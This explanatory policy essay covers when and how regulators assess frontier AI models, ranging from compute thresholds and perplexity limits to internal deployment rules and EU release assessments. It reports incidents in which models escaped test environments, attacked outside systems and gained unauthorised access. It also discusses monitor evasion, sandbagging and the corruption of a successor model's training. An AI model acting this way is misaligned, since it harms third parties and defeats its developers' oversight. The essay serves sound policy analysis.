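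One argument for examining AI developers themselves rests on a comparison with banks and drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, nothing the manufacturer does will normally make it riskier, so regulators can examine each drug. A bank's product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's own procedures fail, so regulators examine the bank. On this view, an AI developer is more like a bank, because it may use one model to train, update or monitor others, and a fault in the first can spread to the others.

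Spending is only loosely related to danger, so a $1 billion threshold could miss a small company that builds a capable model for far less by starting from published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan count it as an advantage that a high threshold spares start-ups and saves officials' time, but this holds only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive. Their definition is also as open to dispute as computing power, because their sample text covers work aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

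A more serious difficulty for assessment is that a training run is approved on a particular day, whereas a company's hiring, security and internal governance go on all year. A spending threshold determines which companies must do assessments, but not when. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose keeping requirements for particular models but placing them inside rules for the company, which would work rather like tiering. Spending would determine which companies need an approved framework, and the framework would determine when each model gets tested.

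Regulators could also use company-wide measurements to decide when assessments are due. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. A law could require a new assessment whenever one of these measurements crossed a set level.

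### Computing power as a trigger

The EU instead starts from the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. A developer can estimate this figure before it starts. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

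where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line.

Article 52(1) of the Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Notice can therefore come before training ends, or even before it begins, but it isn't a request for permission. Under the Code, a signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Suppose a company new to the Code learns on 1 March that the model it starts training that day will meet the condition. It can notify the Commission on 15 March and confirm its framework on 12 April, six weeks into the run.

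*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the original case for basing thresholds on computing power. Computing power was strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model, and it was fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempted small developers automatically.

Each of these advantages has weakened. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, these later stages used to take about 1% of total training computation, and by 2025 observers put them at 10 to 20%. If the figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the model covers only pretraining, a 1% share for later stages brings the total to 9.1 × 10^24, still below the threshold. A 20% share brings it to 11.25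 × 10^24, which is above the threshold, so the model's legal status depends on which computation counts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder questions of the same kind, such as whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, or the computation lost when a run crashes and has to restart from an earlier copy. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, training might never end. And if a model above the threshold produces a more efficient design, a successor below the threshold may be just as capable. Regulators could answer all of these questions, but the answers would need to be precise and regularly revised.

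Training compute has also become less correlated with capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics. That month, the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Reasoning models also perform better when they use more computing power to answer, which a count of training FLOP leaves out.

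Evidence from whole families of models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on OpenAI's own measure of pretraining. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work after pretraining.

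A fixed threshold also covers too many models as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise it, let providers contest the presumption quickly, and explore thresholds based on capability.

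A compute threshold can miss a capable small model and catch a mediocre large one. I still expect regulators to keep it as a first filter, because compute is one of the few quantities a developer knows before paying for a training run.

 

### Tests and forecasts during training

Once a model falls within the Code's scope, signatories must run lighter evaluations throughout its life, at trigger points they choose and justify in their frameworks. The chapter suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer) or affordances (the tools and permissions a model has). A company might test a model every month, at each doubling of training compute, before employees outside the research team get access, and before the model can browse the internet.

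These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the company must either broaden or deepen the assessment, or carry out the full process that the Code otherwise requires before a model goes on the market.

The choice of trigger affects what the tests miss. In a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that tests at each doubling from 10^25 would test at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25, then do almost half of the computation before testing again at the end. Monthly tests would avoid that gap but would miss a sudden improvement when the company lets a finished model use more computation per answer. Using several triggers adds little work if the tests are automatic.

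The Code also requires each signatory to estimate, for every risk with defined tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If its models have reached the second tier for cyberattacks, for example, it must estimate when one will reach the third. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

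This part of the Code is the most like strategic assessment, because it covers models the company has not yet planned. It is useful mainly when combined with the list of mitigations for each risk tier. If the third risk tier is likely within eight months and the security it requires takes a year to build, the company learns early enough that it must either start building now or postpone training.

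### What a developer can predict

How good can such forecasts be? Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the resources that go into pretraining and the quality of the resulting model. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can use them to predict roughly what kind of advance a run will bring. They work best for a quantity called log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. To calculate it, a developer gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

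log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower values are better. A log-perplexity of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A developer can predict the loss of a large training run by fitting a curve to small ones, but it can't tell from the curve what the model will be able to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for log-perplexity as a measure and expects "further transformative capabilities" when it reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on the company's test. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki admits to not knowing what those capabilities will be and adds that developers may not be testing for them.

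The pace of improvement is also hard to foresee. Caputo argued in early 2025 that the era of progress through pretraining was ending. OpenAI's figures for 13 models have since overtaken that view. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the old trend in January 2026 would have allowed seven months for each month of actual progress. (The test text comes from OpenAI's own code and there isn't much of it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact, but doubts this.)

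A developer planning a training run therefore knows its cost and can forecast its loss fairly well if the methods stay the same. Particular abilities are much harder to predict, and the effects of later reinforcement learning are harder still.

### A limit based on perplexity

In a proposal published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki called for developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits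 on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool, but one with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes the three drawbacks.

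Loss doesn't measure the effects of training done after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Companies could also deliberately worsen a model's perplexity score with almost no effort and without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. It could be extremely capable and never come near the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might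 miss subtler ones.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Log-perplexities also can't be compared directly between companies that split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second appears far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference, and Larsen and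 colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a common test text.

A limit that companies obeyed would at most halve the speed of progress, if a finding about open-weight models also held for the leading companies. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure that this would hold for the leading companies, particularly once a limit had left them no other way to improve.

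Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the harms people worry about, but they come later. A developer can watch loss fall during pretraining and stop before it reaches the limit. No one can measure the finished model's ability to evade monitoring until training is over, and by then the only decision left is how to use the model. These measures also face a problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, which is that a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding them brings restrictions.

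The two positions are compatible, since Pachocki also asked for "other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity does not account for later training. Loss is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run, while Kaplan's measures are better suited to deciding what to do afterwards. Larsen and colleagues favour adopting the limit despite its faults, as a standard that developers could improve, but they note that Pachocki did not say who would adjudicate it. They also warn that companies would keep finding better methods while the limit held, and could catch up quickly if it were lifted or broken.

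### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. It wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

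Anthropic set a standard for a generation of models, found that it did not meet the standard, and held back the training run. This is roughly what a plan is for, but the company also decides when it has met the standard.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay has little effect on the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the delay, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress the run would have built on still happens.

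The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it does not measure Anthropic's stated aim. If the extra weeks prevent a theft of the weights, they will be worth far more than three days. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether security has improved, and the evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in its offices would be the obvious people to check.

### The power to stop a run

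Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes to make some of this compulsory. Anthropic had long supported required risk assessments for models on sale. Amodei would now require one every time a company begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, covering alignment, monitoring and security. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would check that safety practices work as the company describes them. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. (Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successors.)

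Unlike the EU's notification, these proposals would attach an assessment to the decision to train and give someone outside the company the power to act on it. They would also let states pass stricter laws, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One possible objection is that such rules would protect large companies from competition. This objection has some force if the rules reach small developers, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford assessors and resident evaluators more easily than a new rival can. A high spending threshold of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would address much of this concern. It is also less clear what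 an incumbent gains from letting the government stop its own training runs.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Lifland also agrees that the government should be able to block training, but expects disputes over every such decision because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, and would pause that research as soon as possible to gain time for a deal with China. If no deal were possible, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

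Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Lifland disagrees mainly with the last claim. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this will take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China. If Lifland is right, assessors examining one run at a time would have to refuse nearly all of them or approve them on little evidence. Governments, probably several together, would then have to decide whether developers should keep building more capable models at all.

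## Use inside the developer before release

A developer's staff start using a model when its training run ends, and sometimes earlier. They have it write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Customers may not get access for weeks or months. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its release. Anthropic staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

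According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), rules on AI often miss internal use before release because lawmakers took their assumptions from product regulation. Product law assumes that the danger starts when a product is sold. That is true of a toaster, which nobody uses before the sale, but a model in internal use is already working, often with fewer restrictions than the public version. Developers use "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or start training runs. If the model corrupts its successor's training data in March, an assessment for release in May comes too late and may not examine the same variant.

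Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the rules. The rules often leave unclear whether they cover internal use. Assessments happen at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and regulators don't know which systems exist.

### When testing becomes use

Under the EU AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", as Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) sets out. A developer whose Dublin office uses a new model to review code would seem to meet this definition. But the Act's duties for the most capable models apply to models rather than AI systems, and Article 2(1)(a) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market.

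Kwon and Casper address this by citing Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles. Under it, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff rarely use a model without connecting it to tools, files and servers, so on this reading the Act covers most internal use.

The European Commission seems to accept part of this. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include use for internal processes. The Commission's *General FAQ* refers to processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Building the next model is arguably essential to an AI company's product, though a company could dispute that. An American developer could also argue that its staff use the model only in California,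 whereas the definition covers a developer's own use in the Union.

Article 2(6), which Mishcon reproduces, exempts from the Act anything that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Recital 25 explains that the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

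Kwon and Casper read Article 2(6) narrowly, as covering, for example, models that researchers build with deliberate flaws to study them. Speeding up work on commercial models would not qualify. Under Article 2(8), however, a developer can test a commercial model freely until it puts the model into service. That date may be hard to identify, because a model can be in use while it is still in development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

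California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, deal with internal use directly and in nearly identical words. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They must review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", though neither law defines "extensively".

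Suppose 5,000 employees use a new model to summarise e-mails, while 20 engineers let it rewrite training code overnight. The e-mail summaries are the more extensive use by headcount, but a fault in the training code could do far more lasting damage. A company that wanted to avoid a review could choose whichever measure of use gave the smaller figure.

### How small changes add up

Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and changes daily in February, with further training, new tools and new ways of working. By March it may be a substantially different system. If the company judged each change immaterial, it had no duty to disclose any of them.

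A model can improve substantially without being reassessed, even if no one acts in bad faith. Suppose a company reassesses a model whenever a single change raises its score on a test of research skill by at least 5%. Over 40 working days, staff make 40 changes that each raise the score by 1%. None triggers a reassessment, but the score ends at 1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.49 times its starting level. If the company had compared each version with the last one it assessed, the fifth change would have triggered a reassessment, because 1.01⁵ ≈ 1.051. Irish planners use a similar approach when they count the turbines that already have permission before approving more.

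Permissions are harder to deal with, because their risks don't add up on a single scale. A model might get permission to read training code one week, to edit it the next, and to start training runs the week after. Each step could look modest, but together they let the model alter its successor without anyone's help. A company that checks ten new tools one at a time doesn't check any of the 45 pairs they form. Teams may also adapt copies of the model for different jobs, and an assessment of the original does not cover their changes.

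The EU's Code of Practice deals with this better than the American laws. It lists access to additional tools and increased inference compute as examples of changes that call for an updated report on a model. But a signatory has to update the report only if it judges that it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. SB 53 and RAISE let each developer write its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. The easiest fix would be to require the company to compare the current system with the last one it assessed, which neither approach does.

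### What regulators learn

After a release, users complain about the model, and researchers and competitors test it. Internal use produces none of this evidence, so regulators depend on what the developer sends them. In California and New York, the developer must send a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summary need not include test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state's law for checking it independently.

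Three months is also long compared with the time a model may spend in internal use. If a model spends six weeks inside the company, starting on a random day, the chance that a quarterly summary falls due in that time is 42/91, or about 46%, so the regulator would more often hear of the model after its release. If the model spends only three weeks there, the chance is 23%.

In the EU, a developer's safety framework describes its processes only in general terms. The detailed results go in a Model Report, which is due when the developer places the model on the market. Delaney and colleagues point out that this report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or oversee other models. By release, though, much of that use is over. Kwon and Casper's reading of Recital 97 might make the report due earlier, because internal use would count as placing the model on the market.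 But they also treat detailed reports as unavailable for purely internal models, which is hard to reconcile with that reading.

A US Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would need to know whom to ask. New York's law partly solves this by making large developers register, though the register covers companies and not their internal models. New York and California also require reports of critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and California protects certain employees who raise concerns. Regulators can learn what went wrong from incident reports, but very little about normal operation.

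### Proposals for internal-use reports

Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a risk report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why that use is safe. They consider two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an insider who misuses it, and organise the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
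|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Tests of its skill at software and AI research, and of its ability to reason covertly | Logs of past misbehaviour; tests that tempt it to misbehave | Its tasks and permissions; how well monitoring and controls work |
| An insider misuses it | How much more it helps with dangerous tasks than public models do | Staff vetting; records of security violations | Who has access; logging and prevention |

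The material on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing it could help a malicious employee. The guide leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code from a model attempting a task beyond its ability. This is a considerable omission, because an accidental error in security software can do as much damage as sabotage.

Charnock and colleagues would cover any model that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This seems the better boundary, because a model that edits training code doesn't become safer when customers get access to it.

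The proposed disclosures cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Developers would report benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They would also report how long models typically work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These reports would help a regulator spot gradual change. For example, a regulator would see if the share under human review fell from 90% to 30% over a year, even if no single step had seemed material.

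Disclosure could give away research strategy, and news that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would limit these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted third parties. They also support letting outsiders run their own tests, citing David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

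### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. MLex (2026) reports that another incident, involving OpenAI's models and a German website, came to light around the start of September.

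A release assessment would have come too late to help Hugging Face, and the AI Act may not have required an earlier one. Lawyers told reporters that Article 2(8) exempts testing from the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that limit seems meant for trials that a company plans to hold outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these tests to leave it.

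Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks it would need updating if the exemption were that broad. The Commission says that internal use "might constitute market placement" and that it will judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky considers this approach too uncertain.

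Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on what else the models were used for. If staff already relied on a model for daily work when it entered the test, its developer had arguably put it into service before the test. The case for the exemption looks much stronger if the model existed only for the test.

The European Commission's inquiries have moved slowly. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Constantin reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests about how they contain and test their models. The Commission says its panel of scientific experts held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

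As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

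### Waiting before use

Anthropic has since described some limits on its internal use, separate from the delay to its next pretraining run. Amodei wrote that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He did not name the model there or give the length of the delay. The company let some internal use continue while it tested, which shows that a developer can limit internal use without stopping it entirely.

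After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces this commitment, which Anthropic calls an experiment. Amodei proposes that legislation start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could lengthen that wait substantially.

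A waiting period leaves time for an assessment before the decision. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, so fourteen days is short. Sixty days would allow three weeks of testing and leave over a month to act on the results.

But the wait covers only capabilities research. Staff could still use the model for security or ordinary programming, and repairing a tool that loads training data might count as either programming or capabilities research. The phrase "significantly greater" also raises the earlier problem of small changes, because a company could introduce a series of slightly better models without ever having to wait.

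Critics have mostly judged the wait by how much it would slow progress. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and assumed, generously, that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. Under those assumptions, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

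In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates come from one forecasting model, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Häggström finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude followed once AI was improving itself, 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

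Like the estimate for the pretraining delay, these figures leave out any faults that testers find, and the company fixes, in the meantime.

### Is a separate assessment worth having?

Researchers alter models constantly, and requiring a report before every experiment would slow down all their work, including safety research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the Act already fails to account for how AI researchers work. The developer will usually test the model again for release a few weeks later, so the earlier report would duplicate some of that work. A company can also switch off a model that only its own staff use, which makes many mistakes easy to correct.

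That last point holds for a bad e-mail summary, but not if someone steals the model's weights or the model has tampered with its successor's training without anyone noticing.

The objection that testing and use have no clean boundary is harder to answer. A model that helps to build its successor is doing useful work while showing its developers how well it performs. Kwon and Casper concede that defining use too broadly would burden legitimate research, and defining it too narrowly would leave a loophole. One option they describe is to base duties on whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators can't easily verify these conditions from outside. A limit on the total computing power a model uses in operation would be easier to verify, but summarizing e-mail for 5,000 people could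 exceed it before a few nights of editing training code did.

Access to sensitive infrastructure seems the most workable trigger for a risk assessment, because somebody has to grant it. When an engineer is about to let a model edit training code, someone is making a decision, the harm has not yet happened, and narrower options are available, such as letting the model propose edits for a person to approve. A researcher studying the model on an isolated machine would not have to write a report.

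This trigger would have missed Anthropic's three incidents, in which a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet without anyone having decided to allow it. A developer would need to assess a test environment before running a capable model in it, and again after changing it. One assessment could cover hundreds of experiments, so it would add little work for each researcher.

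## The decision to release a model

Developers usually announce a release date, set a price and invite customers to sign up, so regulators can easily notice a release. Before release, assessors can test the model itself instead of forecasting what it will do, and the developer can still decide not to release it. This helps to explain why most rules for the most capable models attach to release.

### The EU's full assessment

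The European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to do a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market, as well as lighter tests throughout the model's life. In the full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses them and judges whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Every company must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for other serious risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. It writes scenarios for each risk. A cyberattack scenario might describe a criminal gang with little expertise using the model to find a flaw in hospital software.

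In the analysis, the company gathers background evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model. It works out how each scenario could unfold and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". The Code is stricter about the tests. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals in the scenario, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version with few or no safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

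The company then compares the results with the risk tiers in its safety framework, leaving a safety margin. Suppose the third tier for cyberattacks starts at 60% on a test of hacking tasks, and the new model scores 54%. The testers may have missed some of its ability, and users may later give it better tools. If the company adds 10 points to the score for these uncertainties, it must treat the model as having reached the tier, but it need not if it adds only 5. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin without giving a figure.

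If a risk is unacceptable, the company can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs, or restrict who has access. It then repeats the assessment with the new safeguards in place. Until the risks are acceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model, and may have to withdraw it if it is already on the market.

CSET (2025) observes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to relax them just before a release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some developers treat crossing a threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards. Many developers leave no safety margin. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency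 of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer.

Developers also tend to judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to combine them. If a company accepted four independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The Code requires companies to judge the overall risk but leaves the method to them.

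### The model report

In a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards.

The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. This list is probably the most useful part for anyone who has to act later. A company might write that its case depends on nobody finding a general way around its filter for hacking requests. If somebody then finds one, the company can't easily argue that the discovery doesn't matter.

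Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless the company looks for qualified ones and can't find any, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on light tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The earlier model may have qualified the same way, so a series of slightly more capable models could apparently go without outside testing for some time.

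The Code does not require companies to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing a model. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. Officials may still be waiting for the test results when the public is already using the model. CSET notes that companies have to publish summaries only under limited conditions, so the public learns less than officials do.

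Changes to the model's abilities and tools are not the only reasons for updating the report. The Code's other examples include:

- one of the conditions listed in the report coming true;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- new research showing that the original tests were misleading.

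If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it. A company's most capable models also need a new report every six months, unless their capabilities and tools haven't changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or they count as similarly safe.

### State laws

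American states require less of developers before a release, but more of what they require is public. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit can show whether a company kept to its own rules, but it may come months after a model's release.

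In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws and argues that they are no longer enough. He would require models above a compute threshold to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane.

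### Release in stages

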